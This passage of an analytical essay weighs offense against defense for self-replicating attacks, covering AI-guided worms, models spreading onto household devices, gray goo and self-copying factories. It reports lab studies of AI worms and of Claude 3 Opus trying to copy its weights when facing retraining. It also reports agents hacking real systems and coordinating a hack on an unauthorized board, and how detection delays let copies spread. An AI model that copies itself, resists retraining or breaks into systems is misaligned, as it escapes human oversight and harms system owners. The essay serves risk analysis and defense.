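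In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Five of the 33 machines in the network counted as GPU machines. At those rates, a worm has to capture about ten machines to gain one more place to run the model. If only 1 percent of machines had a suitable GPU, it would have to capture about 145. An AI-guided worm can therefore grow slowly for lack of computing power even when there are plenty of vulnerable hosts.

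### Why a single patch no longer stops the attack

Code Red and WannaCry exploited flaws chosen before their release, so a machine with the right patch was safe from direct infection. A worm that looks for a different way into each machine takes away much of that protection.

Suppose each infected machine can reach 20 others before its owner cleans it, and each of 20 common flaws is present on a tenth of all machines, independently of the rest. An ordinary worm that exploits one flaw infects 2 of those 20 machines on average, so its R is 2, and patching that flaw everywhere brings R to zero. A worm that can exploit any of the 20 flaws finds at least one on 88 percent of machines, so its R is about 17.6. Patching one flaw everywhere lowers this only to 17.3, and after 19 flaws are patched R is still 2.

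This example exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that the worm succeeds with every flaw it finds. But Guan and colleagues show that the list of usable flaws can also grow after release. They added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given public information about the flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An adaptive worm needs only the published description of a new flaw, whereas the author of an ordinary worm would have to release a new version. Owners often take months to install the patch.

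Defenses that don't depend on a particular flaw are more reliable. If the owner divides the network so that each machine can reach only 5 percent as many others, R in the example falls from 17.6 to 0.88, whichever flaws remain. The test network had no divisions, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They also suggest using the same kind of AI to find and fix weaknesses before a worm arrives.

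### What stolen computing costs

Guan and colleagues write that because the worm runs on stolen computers, "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero". They acknowledge that earlier worms also spread at almost no cost to their creators. But adapting an attack to each victim had always cost money. Herley's argument that most attacks don't scale relies on that cost, and a model running on a victim's own hardware removes it.

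The saving could be large. Suppose it takes two days on one GPU to capture each new machine, and the GPU rents for $1.50 an hour. An attacker who pays for the computing spends $72 per victim, or $72 million for a million victims. If each victim loses $1,000, the loss ratio can't rise above 14. An attacker who uses stolen GPUs avoids the $72 cost, and the loss ratio grows with the number of victims.

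The GPU's owner still pays for a few dollars' worth of electricity and loses the use of the machine, which adds to the damage. A criminal who wants money could instead sell the stolen computing time, perhaps for close to $72, and economists would count that lost income as a cost of spreading the worm. An attacker who only wants to cause damage would not care about the lost income.

Replication also takes time and can alert defenders, and both affect R directly. The worm makes hundreds of requests to the model for each target, so it takes days where Slammer took minutes. Copying a model attracts attention because of its size. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Air and colleagues list other signs that defenders could look for, such as unusual GPU use and network scanning, but warn that companies working with AI often move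 large models for ordinary reasons.

If each copy has its own GPU and captures another such machine every two days, R is one when defenders take two days to find and remove each copy. The security firm Mandiant puts the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days, which would give an R of 5. If defenders cut that to one day, R would be 0.5, and the attacker would have to keep paying for new releases. For Slammer, defenders would have had to remove each copy within about 12 seconds to hold R at one, which is too fast for any human response.

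The claim of zero marginal cost is therefore correct about the attacker's money as long as R stays above one. The experiment doesn't show whether it would on a defended network, because nobody was trying to remove the worm. The attacker also has the fixed cost of developing the worm. Guan and colleagues attribute much of its success to the software they built around the model, and they withheld the details to make it harder to copy.

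### Spread through household devices

Cheap devices could remove the need for expensive GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes models that spread through products such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. At three days per doubling, a thousand infected devices would become about a million in a month.

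Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main experiments. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. In another, they placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed every step.

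The two experiments have not yet been combined, because models small enough to run on the devices can do many of the steps but make mistakes when putting them together, and GLM-5.2 is too big to run there. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in a simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, points out that the simulated devices gave access without a password, and that properly secured ones would be much harder to enter.

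Spreading a model over many devices also makes each copy fragile. If owners unplug 5 percent of TV boxes each day, the chance that all 15 boxes in a group stay on all day is only 46 percent. Spare boxes could help, but each copy would then have to capture more than 15 devices to replace itself. The boxes also have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down and could reveal it.

On the other hand, vulnerable hosts clearly exist. Arntz mentions Mirai, malicious software that took over large numbers of routers and security cameras without any AI. An AI model might also be able to handle unfamiliar devices. In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

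One result suggests that such a replicator could improve as it spreads. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a new model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent later. If R rises in proportion, a replicator that starts with an R of 0.6 could reach 1.1, provided the original line survives long enough to learn. A poorly adapted pathogen can improve in a similar way through a helpful mutation, but the replicator's improvement comes from recorded experience rather than chance.

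### The skeptics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes his complaints that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were explicitly instructed to spread, and that the target machines let anyone in.

Similar objections apply to the other studies. Air and colleagues told the agent which server to attack, and that server stored its login details where real servers rarely do. Guan and colleagues planted at least one flaw in every machine and ran no antivirus or intrusion detection software. Model weights are also large and hard to move unnoticed.

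As of early December 2026, every published demonstration of AI replication appears to have taken place in a laboratory, but AI agents have broken into real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude models entered outside systems during security tests because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Breaking in is only part of replication, so these incidents don't show whether AI systems can replicate outside a laboratory.

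Some of the objections have good answers. The explicit orders are a weakness only if the claim is that models will spread on their own initiative, since a human attacker would give the same orders. Guan and colleagues took the flaws they planted from lists of weaknesses that attackers use in practice. They also left out features that would help the worm hide, so both the attack and the defense were weaker than they might be in reality. Large weights are becoming less of a problem as small models improve. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website without being told to, which avoids a large transfer between the two machines but allows the website to block the download.

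The lack of easy targets is a stronger objection. Guan and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the worm could find a few vulnerable machines in a mostly secure network. Suppose only one machine in ten is vulnerable, and the worm spends as long on a secure machine as on a vulnerable one. A capture that took two days would then take about 20. Even if defenders needed 10 days to detect each copy, R would fall from 5 to 0.5. An attacker could reduce the delay by using a model that quickly recognizes machines it can't break into, but nobody has measured how well that works at scale.

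The skeptics are probably right that people who use AI to improve their attacks are a bigger threat at present than AI systems that go rogue. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, whom Arntz cites, holds this view, and experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say much the same about criminals who automate known methods. But the absence of an outbreak so far is weak evidence about the next few years, because the laboratory results are recent and the main weaknesses observed were errors in writing attack code and setting up software, which newer models make less often.

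### Models that pay for their own computers

A model that rents its computers doesn't need vulnerable machines. It has to earn more than it spends and keep its accounts open.

Suppose a copy rents a GPU for $36 a day and needs a month's rent, $1,080, to start another copy. Suppose also that providers find and close its account after 60 days on average.

| Daily income | Daily surplus | Time to pay for a new copy | R |
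| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | None | Never | 0 |
| $46 | $10 | 108 days | 0.6 |
| $54 | $18 | 60 days | 1 |
| $72 | $36 | 30 days | 2 |

Covering the rent is therefore not enough for growth. As the number of copies increases, they compete for the same customers or victims, which lowers their average income. With these numbers, growth stops when average income falls to $54 a day, even if plenty of computers are still available to rent. A more capable model might earn more, but it would usually need more expensive hardware.

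There is much less evidence about this kind of replication than about hacking. The models that Black and colleagues tested could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks. Computing and payment providers could therefore stop many copies by refusing customers they can't identify. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses a proposed hosting service for agents that would avoid human control. According to the post, the service is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

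An AI system that pays for its own copies isn't necessarily attacking anyone. In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, one participant argues that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with ordinary trade, so most self-replicating agents might be ones people are happy to do business with. This may be too optimistic, because an agent without a legal identity can't take many ordinary jobs, and fraud might pay it better. But if an agent does earn its money honestly, its customers benefit, so the number of copies is a poor measure of harm.

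### When there is no human attacker

An AI system might also start copying itself even though nobody wanted it to. There is then no attacker's budget to measure. If it is counted as zero, the cost ratio is zero however much the defenders have spent, and the loss ratio is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Each measure therefore gives the same result for an accident that ends after two copies as for one that spreads worldwide.

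The cost of training the model is a poor substitute. A developer might spend $100 million to create a useful product, and would spend the same whether or not a copy later escaped. The figure doesn't measure how difficult the escape was or how much damage the copy could do.

There is some evidence that models will try to copy themselves under certain conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes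 a newer test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agents' services.

Researchers designed all of these situations to provoke the behavior. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. This suggests that the ability to self-replicate has grown much faster than any tendency to do so unprompted.

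Harmful hacking can happen without such a tendency. In the incidents that Axios reports, the Claude models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that spent several days on an unauthorized message board coordinating a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model could similarly start copying itself in a mistaken attempt to finish an assigned task.

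When there is no attacker, the number of releases depends on how often people run capable agents and how often one escapes, rather than on how many people are able and willing to attack. Suppose people start 100 million agent sessions a day, and one in 10 billion produces a replicator that gets out. That would mean one release every 100 days, without anybody paying for it. If R is above one, a large outbreak will eventually happen.

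Threats of retaliation and fear of self-infection can't restrain a replicator that nobody chose to release. Making worms more expensive to build doesn't help much either. Developers can still prevent releases by limiting what agents have access to and by guarding the weights of their strongest models. Those models are hard to run outside a data center, so the most likely replicator in the near term is a smaller open-weight model. A stronger model might install it, as Opus 4.6 did with Qwen.

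The largest AI developers now give replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but removed it from the thresholds for that level of protection in its 2026 policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. These decisions leave more of the defense to others, who can reduce R by securing machines or shorten the response delay, but can't control how many releases there will be.

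## Self-replicating machines and their physical limits

Worms and AI systems copy only information, so they depend on computers that people have already built. A machine that could also build its own hardware would be limited by energy, raw materials and heat instead. Nobody has built such a machine, so most of the numbers in this section are calculations, and the observations come from much simpler devices.

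### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. As Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the design has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever machine a description specifies
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which switches the other two on in turn
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

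The copier first duplicates the description. The constructor then follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and attaches the duplicate to them to complete a second machine.

The machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells, where ribosomes follow the genetic instructions and enzymes called DNA polymerases copy them. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that without a copier, a constructor can still build a copy of itself from its own description, but that copy has no description to work from and so cannot build another.

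The description can also include an extra device, which each new machine builds along with a copy of itself. This device would be a useful product in a factory and the payload in an attack.

The design leaves out much of what makes physical replication hard. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the field, it does not cover fuel or self-repair. It also assumes a stockroom full of finished parts. Von Neumann warned that overly complex parts would make the problem trivial, since a robot that only had to switch on a finished robot would hardly be copying itself.

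### What people have built so far

Von Neumann's only detailed design was for a simulated grid, in which one machine and its description fill about 200,000 squares. No computer of the time could run it. About forty years later, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) presented the first working version, which was simplified. More mechanical designs also exist mainly as simulations. For example, *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) models machines that sort, copy and build with a small set of basic blocks.

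The latest hardware is still far from this. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes small modules that each contain motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets. A person steered a robot made of five modules toward five spare ones, which attached by magnet, folded into a second robot and separated. This worked once with five modules and once with a three-module design. The new robots could move, but the researchers have not yet tested whether these robots can copy themselves. The parts are also very complex by von Neumann's standard, because each module is nearly a robot already.

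Bacteria are the best evidence that physical self-replication from raw materials is possible. The fastest copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, but each species can live on only certain foods.

### How fast a runaway replicator could grow

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that molecule-sized machines might outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as gray goo. The physicist Freeman Dyson had raised a similar concern in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote.

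*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to quantify the danger. Its main scenario involves replicators that eat living things, which contain both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock has very little usable energy.

Freitas estimates that the smallest such replicator would have about 70 million atoms. Each of its two arms could place about a million molecules per second, so it would copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. One replicator would need about 109 doublings, or three hours, to use up all the carbon in living things. These figures are for an imaginary machine that can digest anything from wood to bacteria and never breaks down.

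Self-replicating machines that drift on the wind at 10 meters per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one release site, or six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. The time falls with the square root of the number of sites, so an attacker has to pay for four times as many sites to halve it. A faster attack therefore costs more, even though copying has no marginal cost.

Scarce elements also slow growth. In the designs Freitas examined, sulfur makes up 4 to 8 percent of the weight, compared with 0.2 percent of the human body. Waiting for enough sulfur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, or a little over an hour. But 109 doublings at that pace would still take only about five days, and a better design might need less sulfur.

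### Heat and the chance of detection

The most important limit in Freitas's paper is waste heat. The Earth gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so for any temperature T there is a maximum amount of heat that replicators can add. If their last doubling releases energy E, it must take at least

E / (4πr²εσT⁴ − S)

where r is the Earth's radius, ε is how well its surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and S is the heat from sunlight. The table gives the results for different amounts of heat per kilogram of new replicators. It ignores greenhouse gases, which would make the warming worse.

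| Warming | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kg | At 10 megajoules per kg | At 0.1 megajoules per kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considers 100 megajoules realistic for a machine this complicated. Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules is possible in theory, but nobody has a design that achieves it.

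Freitas's main estimate, that the attack would take about 20 months, comes from the top row. It applies to an attack that warms the planet by only 4°C, which is near the level that climate scientists would notice immediately. A faster attack is possible, but it would warm the planet more and be easier to detect.

The 20-month estimate also looks too long. Keeping the planet 4°C warmer for 20 months would take about five times the heat that Freitas estimates would be released by burning all life on Earth. Replicators that got their energy from living things could not produce that much heat. With the energy available, they could finish in about four months at the same temperature.

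Heat also does little to slow the early stages. If Freitas's replicators are already spread around the world and warming is capped at 19°C, heat starts to limit their growth only when they weigh about 50 million tons, which they would reach in less than three hours. The rest of the growth would take about seven months by Freitas's figures. Defenders would have time to act during those months, but the replicators would already be everywhere.

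An attacker could avoid thermal detection by making the replicators slower, but then the attack would take many years. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to destroy between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter each year to outpace plant regrowth. Defenders could still find them by sampling soil, water and air.

### Airborne replicators

Replicators that float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight would be much harder to detect early by their heat, because they use energy that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. They would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas considers very difficult but not impossible.

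In this calculation, the replicators block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Defenders who first notice them at 1 percent have three and a half hours before all sunlight is blocked. The replicators then run short of energy, and their growth is no longer exponential.

As a defense, Freitas proposes dropping tiny, non-replicating robots from a million sites. Each robot would carry a piece of a net that filters the air, and together the robots would weigh 88,000 tons. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day, and the sky would go dark long before it ended. Better dust monitors might detect the replicators at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but that would give only about 14 hours' warning. Sweeping the air in 15 minutes would require 10,000 times as much netting, or about 44 million tons.

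The defense might still work, since people and most plants could survive a few dark days. But defenders would have to build and position it before anyone released a replicator, and its cost would depend on the size of the atmosphere rather than on what the attacker spent.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker doesn't need to turn the whole biosphere into replicators. Freitas thinks the best strategy would be to let them multiply quietly near a target, then have them all stop copying themselves and start destroying.

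While the replicators are still multiplying, defensive machines have an advantage because they don't have to copy themselves or hide. They can hold the replicators' numbers steady if

defenders' mass ≥ (time to disable one replicator / copying time) × replicators' mass

If disabling a replicator takes 10 seconds and a replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself, a million tons of defensive machines can hold back 10 million tons of replicators. A larger mass of replicators grows faster than the defensive machines can disable it, just as a worm can outgrow a fixed number of repair teams. Once the destruction starts, the defenders' only advantage is what they prepared beforehand.

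Freitas recommends an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that can forage for themselves, along with infrared monitoring by satellite and long-term research on defenses. The moratorium is much narrower than a ban on molecular nanotechnology, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defense. That argument is plausible if the research is easy to hide, but it depends on how people would behave and doesn't follow from the physics.

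### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler later came to think that gray goo was getting too much attention. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he summarizes "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. Its main argument is that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. A factory could contain many tiny machines that are fixed in place and can't use natural materials.

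Such a factory can still expand its capacity exponentially. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a scheme in which one robotic arm builds a second, the two build two more, and so on. The arms must be supplied with ready-made parts, electricity and control signals, so growth stops when the operator cuts off any of these, and an arm outside the factory has an R of zero.

If free-living replicators are harder to build and less useful, companies have no reason to make them, which is a good answer to the fear of accidents. Freitas also thinks they are highly unlikely to arise by accident.

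Phoenix and Drexler's approach doesn't address deliberate misuse. They accept that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, and an attacker might want one because it needs no further support. Under their approach, the attacker would at least have to pay for the whole design, since there would be no commercial version to copy or steal. But the factories could make large numbers of ordinary weapons. Drexler complains that the panic over gray goo drew attention away from this kind of strategic competition.

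### Factories that build factories

An industry can also use its own products to expand. This is slower than molecular replication, but it needs no new physics, and parts of it already exist. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH began production in September 2026 at a plant that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. According to the company, robots help with manufacturing, testing and storage there (Kanchwala, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, 2026).

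Current robotics is a long way from a factory that copies itself. Industry executives in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) report that humanoid robots still struggle when a task departs from a programmed routine. A self-copying factory would also have to make its own chips, motors and machine tools, or get them elsewhere.

A shortage of a few parts can greatly slow self-replication. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes proposed lunar factories that would at first get their electronics, motors and sensors from Earth. Suppose each factory can build another every year but needs a ton of these parts to do so. With unlimited parts, one factory becomes about a million in 20 years. If only 10 tons arrive each year, it becomes 176. Whoever controls the parts can therefore stop exponential growth, at least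 until the factories can make the parts themselves.

The owner of a growing industry can switch it to making weapons at any time. Suppose a factory can make either a copy of itself or 100 missiles each year. An owner who makes missiles from the start has 1,000 after ten years. One who builds factories for nine years and missiles in the tenth has 51,200. Both paid for the same first factory, so initial spending is a poor predictor of the final force's size.

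But the second owner has no missiles for nine years, and an opponent could destroy the factories before they are useful in a war. A defender can use the same method to build interceptors. Exponential industry therefore favors whichever side, attacker or defender, starts first and survives while it invests in growth. In this example, a one-year head start doubles the final force.

### Space probes

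The most extreme calculation of this kind is in *Eternity in six hours*, where Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask how easily a civilization could spread to other galaxies, because easy expansion would make it more puzzling that we see no aliens. They assume full automation and self-replicating machines, and otherwise try to stay within known physics.

Their plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, launch the material into space and turn it into more solar collectors, which send power back to Mercury. The plan assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power goes into launching material, half of the material is usable, and processing takes five years. The first square kilometer would then power the launch of enough material in five years to build about 670 more square kilometers of collectors.

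Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four, and the collectors then capture most of the sun's light. Starting with only 1,500 square meters of panels would add about five years. The initial investment is therefore tiny compared with the resources it eventually makes available.

Six hours of that power could launch about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes at 80 percent of the speed of light, two for each galaxy they could reach. This assumes that the replicator inside each probe weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg base that weight on seeds and acorns. These are evidence that small replicators can build large structures on Earth, but not that they could do so on an asteroid. With a 500-ton replicator, the launches would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust between galaxies and rocket efficiency the weakest.

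Distance makes it very hard to respond to such a probe. Suppose one leaves at 80 percent of light speed for a star 10 light-years away. It arrives after 12.5 years, and people there see the launch only 2.5 years before it arrives. At 99 percent of light speed, they have 37 days. If defenders at the launch site notice a year late and send their own probe at the same speed, it arrives a year after the first. If the target is a very distant galaxy, the defenders' probe may never arrive, because the universe is expanding.

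The only reliable defense is to reach the destination first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization might send "police probes" everywhere to stop others from expanding, but they note that every other civilization would have reason to regard the probes as an attack. Jervis's worry about striking first applies here on a much larger scale.

Distance also slows the attacker. A replicator that spreads outward at constant speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time, so in ten times as long it reaches 1,000 times the volume. Exponential growth would soon far exceed this.

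### Which limits protect defenders

A physical limit protects defenders if it stops the replicator before it does unacceptable damage, or gives them enough time to stop it. Most of the limits above don't reliably do either.

| Limit | Evidence | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts the replicator can't make | Observed in today's modular robots | Protects, if defenders control the supply |
| Heat from replicators that eat living things | Calculated, assuming 100 megajoules per kg | Gives months of warning, but protects only with defenses ready |
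| Sunlight | Measured supply, calculated growth | Ends exponential growth, but only after the sky is dark |
| Scarce elements | Measured abundance, calculated delay | Slows the attack until someone finds a better design |
| Spread by wind | Calculated | Slows the attack unless the attacker pays for more release sites |
| Distance in space | Light speed is well tested, the probes are calculated | Slows the attack and the response |

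Defenders can do the most about the first of these. They can guard chip factories and refuse to sell certain parts, but they can't change how fast the Earth radiates heat. Requiring replicators to depend on outside parts or power also works however fast they copy themselves, which matters because estimates of that speed are so uncertain.

For now, as with mirror bacteria, the main protection is that nobody knows how to build a free-living mechanical replicator at any price.

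## What offense dominance can mean when attacks replicate

When an attack has an R above one, the cost ratio can be the same for a nuisance and a catastrophe. At least four definitions of offense dominance avoid this problem. Analysts can count more costs, or they can ask whether defenders can stop the spread, respond in time, or survive the worst attack that someone could cheaply launch. Only the last definition has been published in nearly complete form. The others are reconstructions of arguments that people have made more loosely.

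### Counting all the costs

The total-cost test corrects Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. The attacker's total includes the fixed cost and the cost of every release. The defenders' total includes the cost of protection, the cost of response and the damage that still occurs, at the level of protection that minimizes this total. Offense dominates if the attacker's total is lower.

In the billion-host example, a large outbreak costs the defenders a total of $516 billion if they have protected 20 percent of hosts and $192 billion if they have protected 40 percent. Just above the 50 percent threshold, their total is about $5 billion. Counting the damage clearly improves on the original ratio, which leaves out these savings. But the worm costs only $1 million, so even then offense dominates by a factor of about 5,000.

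The closest published definition, in Slayton (2017), *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, compares the value minus the cost of an offensive operation with the value minus the cost of a defensive one. It therefore counts what the attack is worth to the attacker as well as what it costs. WannaCry did at least $1 billion in damage but brought in well under $1 million in ransom, so a criminal who had paid $1 million for the exploit would have lost money.

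The total-cost test is useful for deciding how much to spend on protection, but less so for comparing threats, because nearly every replicator with an R above one fails it by a huge margin.

### Keeping R below one

Under the containment test, offense dominates if defenders can't afford, year after year, to keep R below one. R has to stay below one in every connected group of hosts and against every replicator an attacker could plausibly release, with some margin for mutation and mistakes.

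The last condition can be expensive to meet. If protection against one software flaw costs $5 billion and attackers find ten new flaws a year, defenders would spend $50 billion a year. Dividing networks into compartments might cost more at first but would work against all ten. Meeting the condition also depends on people's patience, since a country can keep R below one with a lockdown for a few months but not for decades.

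This test is a reconstruction. The closest published example is a story about a pandemic in 2042, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tells in *d/acc* (2025). In the story, air filters have already reduced the spread of the virus, and the pandemic dies out because 60 percent of people wear a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. If those people stopped transmitting the virus completely and everyone else behaved as usual, the filters would already have had to bring R below 2.5. For a virus with an R of 10, the filters alone would have to prevent more than three quarters of transmission.

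The containment test has two weaknesses. It is based on what defenders could afford, which may be very different from what they have bought. An R of 0.98 also counts as a success for defense under the test, even if releases are so cheap that the attacker can make millions of them.

### Responding in time

The response-time test starts with a limit on acceptable harm. If defenders detect an attack at D copies, the number of copies doubles every d days, and the limit is H copies, the time available is

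d × log₂(H / D)

Offense dominates if an effective response takes longer than the attack takes to grow from detection to the limit. If defenders detect the attack at 1,000 copies and the limit is one million, they have about ten doublings to respond. That is 50 days for a virus that doubles every five days, and 85 seconds for Slammer.

The formula only rearranges the delay formula, but the argument behind it is common. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this argument to microbes and adds that defenders need deeper knowledge than attackers, because repairing life is harder than damaging it.

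Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, describes a typical online argument in which one person warns that AI will help people make bioweapons and another replies that AI can make a vaccine. The reply is weak because most of the response time goes to testing the vaccine, manufacturing it and getting it to everyone, rather than designing it.

Steps that nobody can speed up become more important as technology improves. Suppose a response takes 60 days, including 30 days of trials that can't be shortened, and the attack doubles every five days. If everything else then becomes twice as fast, the response takes 45 days and the attack doubles every two and a half. The attack now doubles 18 times during the response instead of 12, so defenders face 64 times as many copies even though both sides improved equally.

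Lohn finds that layered defenses are similarly sensitive to speed. In the earlier example with 15 layers, if each layer took 22 attempts to break instead of 20, each attacker would have to avoid detection 30 more times, and the defenders could face more than four times as many attackers at the same risk. Defenders can slow attackers down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or by locking accounts.

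### Surviving the worst cheap attack

The worst-loss test measures how much damage someone with a small budget could do against today's defenses. Offense dominates if the damage is more than society can survive. The analyst has to choose a budget, such as $1 million, and a limit on losses.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or if world economic output falls by more than half for more than a decade. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use one even if they suffered greatly for it, and those few would be enough to make cities uninhabitable.

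Bostrom also considers how easy the attack is. A more destructive attack can make the world vulnerable even if it is harder to carry out. If 1,000 people are capable of a devastating attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying one out in any year, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is over 99 percent. With only ten such people, the chance is about 5 percent.

This test also covers attacks that don't replicate, such as Bostrom's bombs, but replication is one of the few ways a small budget can cause such a large loss. The main drawback is that the test leaves out all losses below the limit, so defense would count as successful even if a worm did $100 billion in damage every year.

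### The four tests compared

The table applies the tests to each kind of replicator.

| Replicator | Total cost | Containment | Response time | Worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pathogens | Offense: a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars | Possibly defense: filters and respirators are cheap, but untested at full scale | Offense: even a 100-day vaccine allows 20 doublings at five days each | Possibly offense, if someone can make a much worse pathogen than the COVID-19 virus |
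| Computer worms | Offense: NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage | Mostly defense: large worms became rare after automatic updates and better email filters | Offense for worms as fast as Slammer | Defense: a rough upper limit of $150 billion is far below Bostrom's |
| AI systems that copy themselves | Unclear: the ratio is zero if nobody meant to attack | Unclear: nobody tried to remove the worm in the main experiment | Unclear: copying is slow, but so is detection | Unknown |
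| Self-replicating machines | Impossible to calculate: nobody can build a free-living one | Defense today: copying stops when supplied parts run out | Offense in calculations: airborne replicators could darken the sky within hours of detection | Defense today: no budget is large enough |

The entries for worms come mostly from real outbreaks, while those for machines combine evidence from today's simple robots with calculations about hypothetical ones. The AI row is the least certain because the experiments tested the systems against poorly defended targets.

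The tests can give different results even for a single disease. Suppose a virus has an R of 3 and infections double every three days. A $50 respirator for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $17 billion, or less than $2 billion a year if the respirators last ten years in storage. If the respirators covered 70 percent of contacts, R would fall to about 0.9. Defense dominates easily under the containment test.

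Now suppose nobody has bought the respirators, and manufacturers need 60 days to make and deliver them after doctors detect the first 1,000 infections. Infections could double 20 times in those 60 days, which would take the total past a billion if the country had that many people. The epidemic would be largely over before the respirators arrived, so offense dominates on the response-time test. Anyone who calls defense "affordable" should therefore say whether someone has already bought it.

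### Whether there is a single balance

Many scholars think it is a mistake to look for a single offense-defense balance. Slayton argues that sweeping claims about the balance in cyberspace are misguided, because it depends on the skills and technology of particular organizations. Slayton's brief for the Belfer Center attributes most of offense's apparent advantage to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management.

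*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. People use the term "balance" for different things, including the risk of war, spending, damage, coercion and inconvenience. Lohn concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask how to move the balance toward defense.

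This argument is right about most attacks, but it needs to be modified for replicators that spread indiscriminately. If 100 countries have ten million hosts each, and all the hosts mix freely, a worm aimed at any one country starts the same outbreak, so the choice of target hardly matters. If the outbreak costs $188 billion, each country loses about $1.9 billion. An analyst who compares the attacker with its intended target counts only 1 percent of the damage, and averaging over every possible pair of countries still gives 1 percent. In the real case of NotPetya, most of the damage fell outside Ukraine, the intended target.

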